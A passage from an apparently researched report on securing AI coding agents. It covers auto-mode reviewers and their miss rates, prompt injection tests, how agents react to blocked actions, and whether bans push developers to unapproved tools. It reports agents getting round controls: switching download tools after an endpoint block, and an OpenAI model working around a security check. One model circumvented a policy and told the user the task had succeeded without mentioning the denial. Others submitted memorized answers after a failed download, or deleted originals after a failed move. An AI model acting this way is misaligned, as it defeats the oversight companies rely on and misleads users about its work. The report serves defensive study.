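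Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because more of them involve production systems. Auto mode users may give their agents longer tasks, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are therefore weak evidence that auto mode itself reduces harm.

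### How an automatic reviewer decides

Auto mode allows tools that only read or search to run without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder without review, because developers can usually undo them through version control. It follows narrow allow rules, such as one for a code formatter, but ignores broad ones that could let the agent run arbitrary code. The reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

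The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool output because it may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

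The classifier checks the action against more than 20 rules for blocking things such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company or weakening security settings. It then considers the exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

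To save time, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it flags. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick decision alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the longer reasoning reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses so that users would be interrupted far less often. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts.

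Codex's automatic reviewer considers only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It refused seven, and only three of those refusals led Codex to stop and ask the user.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked for its own staff:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
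- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

All three are overeager actions, and each could have done serious damage. However, Anthropic chose them as examples of success and does not report how many similar actions auto mode allowed. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, but Vorwerck does not say how many of those blocks were correct.

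### Why reported miss rates range from 11% to 81%

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic, of which auto mode allowed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out those nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

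An independent test produced much worse results. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks on simulated systems for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The tasks involved deleting old branches or stored files, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Many instructions were deliberately vague, such as saying that a job "could use attention", and the systems contained items that resembled the intended targets but that the agent had no permission to touch. The researchers checked each of the 253 actions that changed something.

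| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The difficulty of the tasks explains much of the difference. Anthropic showed its testers clearly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues often made the dangerous action look almost identical to the permitted one. For example, cancelling a colleague's job looks much like cancelling the user's own, and a classifier that can't see tool output may be unable to tell them apart. Anthropic's false alarm rate is also low because ordinary work includes many routine actions that are easy to approve.

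The tests also differed in what they counted. In the April test, 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not review. Of these edits, 51 were unsafe, and the 81.0% figure counts all 51 as misses. The files in these simulated projects controlled running jobs and stored data, so an edit could have immediate effects. In a project that contains only source code, an unwanted edit is usually easier to undo.

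Ji and colleagues say that their figures do not contradict Anthropic's and should not be taken as rates in ordinary use. They tested one model on invented tasks, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. They also used a Claude model to judge the actions, although a human agreed with it on 44 of 50. The test shows that auto mode was weak in April on vague requests that affect live systems. It did not compare auto mode with human reviewers, and a developer who knew which jobs were theirs might have caught some of the errors.

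Reviewers that judge only the text of a command also have the `make clean` problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested six existing systems on tasks in which a harmless-looking command launched a harmful program. Each system allowed the harm in at least 35.3% of the tasks. A new reviewer that ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and then examined the effects allowed it in 7.8%. The study's version of Anthropic's auto mode used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the study didn't test Anthropic's actual product.

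### Tests with attackers

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare agents on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even in bypass mode, so the test could measure little of what auto mode adds. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

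In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, the classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier also caught about half of those it had previously missed. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

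The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August that he believed auto mode was better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers found ways to mislead the company's own reviewer into approving commands, and do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

### Banning bypass mode but keeping the prompts

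An administrator can disable bypass mode with one line of managed settings. If the company also turns off auto mode, developers who used to skip every prompt have to answer them. Some will read the requests, and others will approve them by habit or write broad allow rules. Auto mode would have suspended those rules, but Manual mode applies them in full. The company then has a record of human approval for commands that people may not have read.

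The administrator can block developers' own permission rules by setting `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, but this creates more prompts. If the results of Anthropic's experiment apply here, a developer who has already answered 50 prompts would approve about 19 of 20 dangerous commands. That is slightly better than bypass mode, which would run all 20. Nobody has compared the rates of harm at companies with these different policies, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

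The evidence supports saving prompts for the few decisions where a person is likely to know more than a model. A company can allow routine commands by name, let an automatic reviewer handle most of the rest, or use a sandbox so that fewer actions need approval. It can still require a person to approve changes to production. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use auto mode for most work but use their settings to block the most dangerous commands. Anthropic itself says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

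The remaining prompts also have to be easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make consequential actions easier to review and show whether the user can reverse them. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected the agent's code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approving a plan gives people more context than approving single commands. However, an agent can depart from its plan. For actions that no developer should approve, a managed `deny` rule or a credential that lacks the permission is safer than a prompt, because neither depends on anyone's attention.

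## What does an agent do when a control blocks it?

When a control blocks a coding agent, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. This is often harmless, as when the agent gets the same package from an approved source. But the workaround can also lead to the outcome the control exists to prevent. The wording of the refusal affects which happens, and many controls return only a short system error.

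### Agents under company-style restrictions

Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure how security restrictions change an agent's performance. It uses the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server, which agents carry out through a command line. They tested 12 pairings of a model and a harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Each pairing tried every task three times under each of three policies.

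Under the open policy, the agent has administrator rights and can reach any network address. The non-root policy removes only the administrator rights. The strict policy has three parts, all of which Linux enforces:

- **Network:** Programs can reach only the model's provider and 205 listed domains, which include the main code hosts and package registries. The researchers adapted the list from the default allowlist for Claude Code's web version and added nothing for particular tasks.
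- **Files:** Programs can write only to the project folder, temporary folders and the agent's own working folders. They can still read other files, so this part prevents tampering but not theft.
- **Privileges:** The agent runs as an ordinary user and has no way to regain administrator rights.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary errors, such as "403 Forbidden" when they requested a blocked site.

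Under the strict policy, every pairing completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The success rate fell least for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build (7.1 percentage points) and most for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code (18.3 points). The cost per task rose least for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex (16%) and most for Grok 4.5 (167%).

Some of the lost success was unavoidable, because the strict policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of them required the agent to write to a protected folder, and one needed a file from a blocked site. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 tasks still had a solution. The benchmark's own solution worked unchanged for 50 of them, and the researchers wrote new ones for the other 32. On these 82 tasks, the runs ended as follows:

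| Outcome | Open | Non-root | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop in success. The type of failure depended on the pairing. The open-weight models accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the Codex pairings, when they failed, almost always finished in time but with a wrong solution. Wrong solutions may be worse for developers than timeouts because they are harder to notice.

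The frequency of early stops barely changed, which suggests that agents rarely give up. But this measure counts only failed runs that were among the fastest tenth for their task, so an agent that tried several routes before giving up would usually appear under "wrong solution".

The researchers found more direct evidence by reading 200 strict-policy runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 100 on each of two tasks. Success stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, and the median cost roughly tripled on both. The researchers attribute 97% of the cost change to runs in which the agent abandoned the blocked approach and switched to another, such as compiling its tools from source or finding substitute data. A few runs stopped soon after the block and cost little. The 97% figure comes only from GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two hand-picked tasks, so it may not hold for other agents.

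Of the 2,051 strict-policy trials with complete evidence, 675 (33%) recorded at least one blocked action. Network refusals made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, largely because the same trials were refused repeatedly. Trials with any network refusals averaged 10.5 each, and about 62% of network refusals involved a destination already blocked in the same trial. Package installers probably caused some of these repeats, since they retry failed downloads automatically. Agents did not retry after file or privilege errors that looked final.

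All four researchers work for Accomplish AI, an AI company that funded the study. They measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, but not how much harm the restrictions prevent.

### Permitted alternatives and circumvention

One Boundary-Bench task needed a package for the statistics language R. In 31 of 36 strict-policy trials, the agent requested it from the main servers of CRAN, the public library of R packages, but the proxy blocked the request. The agent then tried one mirror after another until it found that an allowed Ubuntu repository also carried the package.

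If the company uses its allowlist to limit downloads to sources it trusts, the agents found a permitted alternative. The researchers' own solutions use the same kind of substitution. If the company had blocked CRAN to keep that package off its machines, the same download would be circumvention, even though the proxy allowed every connection.

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines circumvention by its outcome. An effect is a change that a policy governs, such as a confidential document becoming readable outside the company. Let *D(t)* be the set of effects that the system has denied by step *t* of a session. A denial holds if no action after step *t* produces an effect in *D(t)*, whichever tool the agent uses. An agent that reaches a denied effect with a different command has circumvented the policy, even if no rule mentions that command. To apply this definition,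 the company has to know which effect each rule is meant to prevent. A web error that means only "forbidden" does not give the agent that information.

A case from Sophos's June data is harder to classify. An endpoint rule blocked Codex from downloading a Python installer from python.org with a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files. Codex tried again one second later with a different output location, and about ten minutes later it tried several more variations. Three seconds after those, it switched to another built-in Windows tool, which a second rule blocked.

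The installer was legitimate, but attackers often use the same two tools to download malware. Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to be a sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script. Its rules forbid the download method, not Python, so installing Python from a company software portal would have been allowed. Codex instead used the second tool to attempt the same kind of download the rules exist to stop. Sophos does not report what error Codex received, so it is unclear whether the agent had any sign that a security rule had blocked the download.

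OpenAI has also reported that one of its models worked around a security check while pursuing a user's task. A plausible reason for such behaviour, given by Trębacz and colleagues, is that developers optimize the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

A block can also lead to a bad result when the agent does not circumvent it. The impossible network task in Boundary-Bench was to count the tokens in a dataset that the agent could not download. In 13 strict-policy trials, the agent submitted the exact expected number and passed. Davidovich and colleagues think the models may have memorized the answer. A developer who received the number could not tell from it that the download had failed.

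*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a more destructive response to a failed command. After an attempt to move some folders failed, an agent deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories that had no backup.

### What a refusal should contain

Lian and colleagues tested how the text of a refusal affects what an agent does next. They ran nine models through 43 scenarios, mostly with simulated tools. In each scenario, the agent's first attempt failed, but a second tool could produce the same effect. The error message described the failure as a policy denial or a technical fault, or gave no reason.

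In the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests, every model switched to the second tool less often after a policy denial (3% to 30% of runs) than after a fault (17% to 67%). When the message included no reason, the models behaved much as they did after a fault. This may help explain why agents persisted in Boundary-Bench, where they saw only system errors.

Developers often add advice to error messages so that agents can recover from faults. When a policy denial included one sentence of such advice, seven of the nine models tested went on to produce the denied effect in 46% to 100% of runs. The behavior of the other two hardly changed. In a small test with real software, one model circumvented the policy in nine of ten runs with the advice and in none without it. In all nine runs, it told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the denial.

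This kind of advice is already in use. Lian and colleagues collected 403 distinct denial messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and found that at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most suggestions were harmless, such as editing a template instead of a file that contains secrets.

The researchers then tested remedies on four of the models:

| Change | Denied effect reached, high-risk scenarios | Recovery after a fault |
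|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Instruction not to work around denials | 39% | 71% |
| No recovery advice in denials | 18% | 82% |
| No advice, and the denial covers the effect for the whole session | 0% | 82% |

The result was zero by design, because the system refused every later action that would have produced the denied effect. The researchers had written a check that recognized the effect in each scenario. A company would have to write such checks for its own policies, which is harder than blocking a command. Of 468 rules against shell commands in the public files, 437 matched the text of the command.

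Telling an agent why its action was blocked can also help. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, most of them small, on simulated customer service tasks. A guard checked each action against a formal policy. In one version, the agent learned only that its action had not been carried out. In the other, it also learned which rule it had broken and what was missing, such as the customer's confirmation. With the fuller message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of denied actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of all denied actions. Overall task success did not change significantly.

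The two results are compatible because the advice differed. Sankar and colleagues' hints explained how to meet the policy's requirement, and the guard also checked the next attempt. The advice in Lian and colleagues' test suggested another way to produce the forbidden effect, and the system did not check that route. A refusal message can therefore safely include an instruction to get approval from the database owner, but it should not suggest another tool unless the company has confirmed that the tool is subject to the same policy.

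Firm wording also helped with search tools. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested whether agents declined to answer when a search tool refused. Two models that generally complied declined 83.7% of the time after a refusal with an explanation and 79.5% after one without. A direct instruction worked better than an explanation. A soft warning produced a rate of only 29.2%, 4.8 points higher than no warning.

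*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) reports that coding agents often stop when the boundary is clear. In one test, a service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use". Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here with a DeepSeek model) ran with permission prompts off, and a filter blocked the older route. The agent reported the refusal in all 30 runs, but in one it tried the older route first.

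Dhuri also tested a destructive shortcut and a planted instruction behind the same filter. Across the three tests, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, all of them with OpenCode. The filter blocked every attempt, including seven in a single run. Dhuri designed and scored the study alone and ran each combination once. The study had no version with a vague refusal, so it cannot show that the refusal's clarity made the agents stop.

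OpenAI already gives Codex an explicit instruction like this, which Trębacz and colleagues describe in *Auto-review*. When the automatic reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and is told not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and must otherwise stop and ask the user. *Auto-review* reports that, in use at OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. It does not compare this message with a plainer one or explain how solutions were judged acceptable.

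### An approved route for common needs

An agent has less reason to improvise if the ordinary way of doing a task still works. Nobody in these studies added an approved route and measured the difference, but Boundary-Bench provides indirect evidence:

| Effect of the strict policy | Original solution still worked (50 tasks) | New solution needed (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, open to strict | 73.8% to 71.8% | 70.3% to 54.5% |
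| Average cost compared with the open policy | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |
| Trials with a blocked action | 14.4% | 51.6% |

Success under the open policy was similar in the two groups, so task difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. But the groups contain different tasks, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that opened and closed a route for the same task.

Before deploying an agent, a company could run its usual build and test scripts under the planned restrictions. Where a script fails, an agent will probably look for another way to do the same task. The company could then provide what the script needs, such as an internal package mirror, a preinstalled compiler or a writable scratch folder.

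Preparing these routes can also keep agents from leaving a faulty setup behind. In the R task, the agents' calculations were correct in all but two trials, but each agent had put the package in a folder where a new session could not find it. The restrictions permitted this, but it would have left a developer without a working installation.

Both main vendors let companies loosen controls that interrupt routine work. OpenAI advises companies that see too many review requests to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a particular folder or allowing a specific test command rather than every command that begins with `python`. Anthropic recommends that organizations list their trusted systems for Claude Code's automatic reviewer so that it stops blocking routine internal work.

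Users also need a way to correct a mistaken block. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* describes three episodes in which a tool blocked an action that the user had clearly authorized and offered no way forward. In one, Codex's desktop app would not delete cache folders that the user had already checked, and gave only "blocked by policy" as the reason. In Codex's command-line version, the user can select a recent denial by the automatic reviewer and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

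### Limits on repeated attempts

Codex interrupts its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code also limits repeated denials, but it goes back to asking the user for permission instead of interrupting the turn. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of agents with and without these limits.

Such a limit can stop an agent that keeps asking for the same kind of access, but not one whose first workaround succeeds. Codex's limit also counts only its automatic reviewer's decisions. When EDR or a company firewall blocks a command, the block normally reaches Codex as an ordinary failure, so the limit would probably not have stopped the download attempts Sophos recorded.

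A company could instead count refusals at its network proxy, but it would have to allow for automatic retries. Otherwise, one package installation could reach the limit before the agent had made a second decision. Counting the different destinations or tools an agent tries would better indicate that it was searching for a way around the block.

Lian and colleagues tested a stricter limit, in which the system recorded each denied effect and refused any later attempt to produce it. This limit never interfered with recovery from a technical fault. Among runs that began with a denial, the system refused a further attempt in 61% when denials contained recovery advice and in 15% when they did not.

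## Does banning agents push developers to less protected ones?

If a company bans coding agents, some developers may keep using them through personal accounts or on their own laptops. Critics of bans often assume this happens. IDC's *Shadow AI* (2025) warns that prohibition "will only drive it deeper underground", and Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026) says that outright bans tend to push the behaviour out of view. Neither source gives data from an organization before and after a ban.

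The argument combines four claims:

- Some developers go on using agents after a ban.
- The ban causes some of this use, because those developers would have used an approved agent if they had one.
- The agents they use are less protected than an approved agent would be.
- Total harm is therefore higher than it would be without the ban.

Surveys and network data leave little doubt that some unapproved use continues under bans. The evidence that bans cause unapproved use is weaker and comes mainly from a national ban on a chatbot. Whether the unapproved agents are less protected depends on where developers run them. The data on total harm are too weak to show whether bans increase or reduce it.

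### Surveys of unapproved use

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked more than 1,100 developers about their AI tools for its 2026 State of Code survey. Chatterjee's *Shadow AI is already writing your code* reports that 35% of developers used the ten most popular tools through a personal account instead of a work account. The article also describes the 35% as a share of tool usage, which is a different measure. Development teams used four tools on average, so one developer could have a company account for GitHub Copilot and a personal one for ChatGPT.

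The share was 63% for Perplexity and 52% for ChatGPT, but only 17% for Copilot and for Amazon's coding assistant, which companies often buy for their staff. This fits the idea that developers use company accounts when they have them. But people also use ChatGPT outside work, so they may already have had a personal account.

Developers can use personal accounts without breaking a rule, because some employers reimburse personal subscriptions and others have no policy. Chatterjee does not report how many of the developers worked under a ban.

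Canale and Soulis cite a finding that 44% of employees admitted breaking their employer's AI policies. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The consulting and accounting firm KPMG paid part of the cost, but the university's researchers conducted the study independently. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The workplace results come from about 32,000 of those people. Canale and Soulis also report that 61% of employees had avoided revealing that they used AI.

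In this study, researchers asked about broken rules, so it is more relevant to the question than Sonar's. But an employee can break a policy that doesn't ban any tool, for example by pasting customer data into an approved chatbot. The researchers also finished collecting answers before coding agents were common.

Other surveys give very different figures. Butler reports that 34% of professionals, and about 27% of those in government, use AI tools their organization has not sanctioned. Microsoft, which sells an assistant that companies can approve instead, reports in *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, with 51% doing so every week. The figure most directly about bans comes from Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026), in which 66% of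 office workers admit to secretly using banned tools.

These surveys support the claim that some people keep using AI tools in general after a ban, but they provide little evidence on whether bans cause unapproved use. Suppose 30% of developers at a company with a ban use an agent anyway. If 30% used a personal account before the ban, unapproved use has not changed. If 60% did, the ban has halved it. If only 10% did, because the others had an approved agent, the ban has tripled it. A survey taken after the ban would show 30% in all three cases.

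Comparing companies with and without bans would show the effect of bans only if the companies were otherwise similar. Some companies ban tools after employees have misused them, as Samsung did. If these companies started with more unapproved use than companies without bans, they could still have more after their bans reduced it.

### Why employees work around security rules

Research on workplace security gives reasons to expect workarounds. In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they followed or ignored security policies. They concluded that employees weigh a rule's personal drawbacks and benefits against what it seems to do for the company. Employees will put up with only so much effort for the company's security. Each demand uses up part of this "compliance budget", and once it is gone they start ignoring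 rules, including sensible ones.

A ban is a greater burden for a developer who uses an agent every day than for one who has tried an agent twice, because the burden recurs with every task. The theory also predicts more workarounds at companies whose other controls are burdensome, because a developer who spends the morning on blocked downloads and repeated logins has less patience left for a ban.

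*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on 118 interviews at a multinational company. It reports that some employees cared about security but felt unable to follow the official rules and still do their jobs, so they devised their own protections, usually without the security staff knowing. A developer whose company bans agents might similarly run a personal one in a container, or remove customer names before showing it any code. Unapproved use therefore isn't always careless, though such precautions address only the risks the developer knows about.

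The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency said unapproved AI use can arise when security policies fail to meet business needs, and organizations should aim to reduce it rather than eliminate it. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said organizations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

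The interviews make it plausible that a ban leads some developers to work around it, and they help predict who will try, but they can't show how many do.

### What happens when companies supply an approved tool

If people use personal accounts because they lack an approved tool, supplying one should bring some of them back. Netskope, which sells software that inspects and filters companies' internet traffic, has tracked personal and company-managed AI accounts among its customers. Its January 2026 report used data from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie. The table combines that report with one from mid-2026. The first two columns are the totals Netskope published in January minus the overlap.

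| Apps used, as a share of AI users | October 2024 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-managed only | 21% | 53% | 56% |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 14% |
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 30% |

Netskope attributes the shift away from personal apps to companies deploying approved ones. But the number of AI users in the average organization also tripled during the first year, while the share on personal apps fell from 78% to 47%. In an organization that grew from 100 AI users to 300, the number on personal apps would have nearly doubled, from 78 to about 141. Most of the fall in share could therefore have come from new users who started on a company account, even if few people gave up a personal one.

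Netskope also found that the decline in personal use stopped around March 2026, and that personal use has since risen slightly. By mid-2026, 70% of AI users had a company-managed app, but one in five of those also used a personal one. The January report interprets this overlap as a sign that company tools still lack convenience or features that users want.

Akamai, which also sells network security, reports a similar level of personal use, with 47% of workplace AI conversations going through personal identities. Both companies' figures cover all kinds of AI apps, including ordinary chatbots, so the pattern for coding agents may differ. Netskope also does not separate companies that banned AI from those that approved it late or never had a policy. And this kind of traffic monitoring can miss developers who switch to a phone or home laptop, as critics of bans expect them to.

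Netskope believes blocking works. In the January report, 90% of organizations blocked at least some AI apps, and the average organization had ten blocks that were stopping real attempts to use them. The number of AI apps Netskope tracked grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organization rose only from six to eight. That small rise is weak evidence that blocking works, since many of the new apps might have attracted few users anyway. Netskope doesn't report what people did after being blocked.

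Most of these organizations also block particular apps while approving alternatives. An employee who can't open DeepSeek, which 43% of organizations block, can often use a company chatbot instead. A ban on every coding agent leaves no approved alternative, so it may not succeed as selective blocks have.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The clearest causal evidence comes from Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked it on 1 April over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to them. At the time, ChatGPT was a chatbot that could write code but not run commands on a developer's laptop. The ban still let researchers compare people who suddenly lost a tool with people in nearby countries who kept it.

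Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs of circumvention. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On a 100-point index, Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above this estimate on the first working day of the ban and averaged about 21 points above it for the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

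*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that VPN searches returned to their earlier level after the ban ended, so the ban probably caused the increase. But the searches came from the whole population, and someone who looks up VPNs may never use one to reach ChatGPT.

The effect on developers' work is less clear. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization on GitHub were about half as likely to publish a software release in the first two business days of the ban. Releases recovered quickly, which they took as a sign that developers had found ways around the ban. In 2024, they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users became slightly more productive,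 while experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requested changes).

Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period and more people. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the users who were newest to GitHub and did not change significantly among the rest.

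The two teams disagree about newer users, and the difference in study length doesn't fully explain why. Bonabi and colleagues analysed the first week of the ban separately and found that overall output fell by 8.7%. They counted code contributions, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had been active on a given day. The teams also used different comparison countries and definitions of experience.

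The four-week fall in output that Bonabi and colleagues found suggests that many developers lost access and did without. If nearly all of them had quickly got around the ban, output should have recovered within days. Some Italians evidently did get around it, but neither team could observe which developers used a VPN.

Bonabi and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, which remained available. If many had, output should have fallen less in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others. The difference is consistent with switching, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The researchers found no evidence of substantial switching, though their test could easily have missed a moderate amount.

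### How a company's ban differs

Unlike Italy's regulator, a company controls the laptops its employees use. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so Italians probably used these tools mostly at home. On a managed laptop, application control can stop both the agent and the VPN from starting. Employees who break a company ban also risk their jobs, whereas the Italian regulator acted against OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users.

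On the other hand, Italy's ban also covered people's own phones and computers, while a company's technical controls usually cover only the machines it manages. Employees can switch to a personal laptop without any technical skill. To use a coding agent on the company's code there, they have to sign in to company systems or copy the code over. Many developers would hesitate to do something so conspicuous, but those who do it remove the code from the company's protection entirely.

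Companies can also offer a substitute for a banned agent. Developers who lose Claude Code but keep Codex have much less reason to work around the ban than developers who lose both. The Italian evidence supports the claim that a ban can cause workarounds, but its percentages can't predict how many employees would evade a company ban.

### Whether the unapproved agent is less protected

An unapproved agent almost always lacks some protection. How much it lacks depends on the machine and the account:

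| What the developer uses under a ban | Protection that is missing | Protection that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known agent on the company laptop, with a personal account | Console policy, the company's data contract | Settings from MDM, EDR, network limits, scoped credentials |
| A homemade agent on the company laptop | All managed agent settings, the company's data contract | EDR, network limits, scoped credentials |
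| Any agent on a personal laptop | All controls on the company's machines and network, the data contract | The agent's own defaults, limits set by company servers |

A company that bans an agent has no obvious reason to write a policy for it, so the settings in the first row will often be missing. A policy could still be worthwhile, because strict Claude Code settings delivered through MDM would restrict a copy that someone installed despite the ban. The policy takes little effort to maintain because it doesn't have to support ordinary work.

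A personal laptop is the least protected place to run an agent, but an agent there may have less to damage. If the laptop holds no production credentials and can't reach the internal network, the agent can't delete the company's database. It can still send the company's code to a provider the company has no contract with, and a malicious package can still steal that code. A ban may therefore reduce destructive actions while increasing data exposure.

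Personal accounts sometimes have stronger defaults than enterprise accounts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer became the default on individual plans weeks before it did on Enterprise plans. But users on a personal machine can turn the reviewer off, and no administrator can stop them from choosing bypass mode.

Approval doesn't guarantee protection either. In Netskope's January report, half of organizations had no enforceable data protection policy for generative AI apps. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) describes a survey of 2,000 people by the security company BlackFog. About 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved, without the company's contract or central controls. A company that approves an agent but never deploys its settings is little better protected than one that bans it.

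### When a ban does more harm

Even if a ban causes some unprotected use, it also prevents harm from the approved agents people would otherwise have run. An example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose that under a ban 20% of developers use unprotected agents and the rest use none. With an approved agent, 80% use it with its protections and 5% still use unprotected ones. Let one protected user cause an average of 1 unit of harm a year and one unprotected user *r* units. For every 100 developers, the expected harm is:

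- under the ban, 20*r*
- with approval, 80 + 5*r*

The ban does more harm than approval only if 20*r* exceeds 80 + 5*r*, which means *r* must be above 80/15, or about 5.3. If an unprotected user is three times as risky as a protected one, the ban leads to 60 units of harm and approval leads to 95. At ten times the risk, the ban leads to 200 units and approval leads to 130.

In general, the ban does more harm when

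*r* > *a* / (*b* − *c*)

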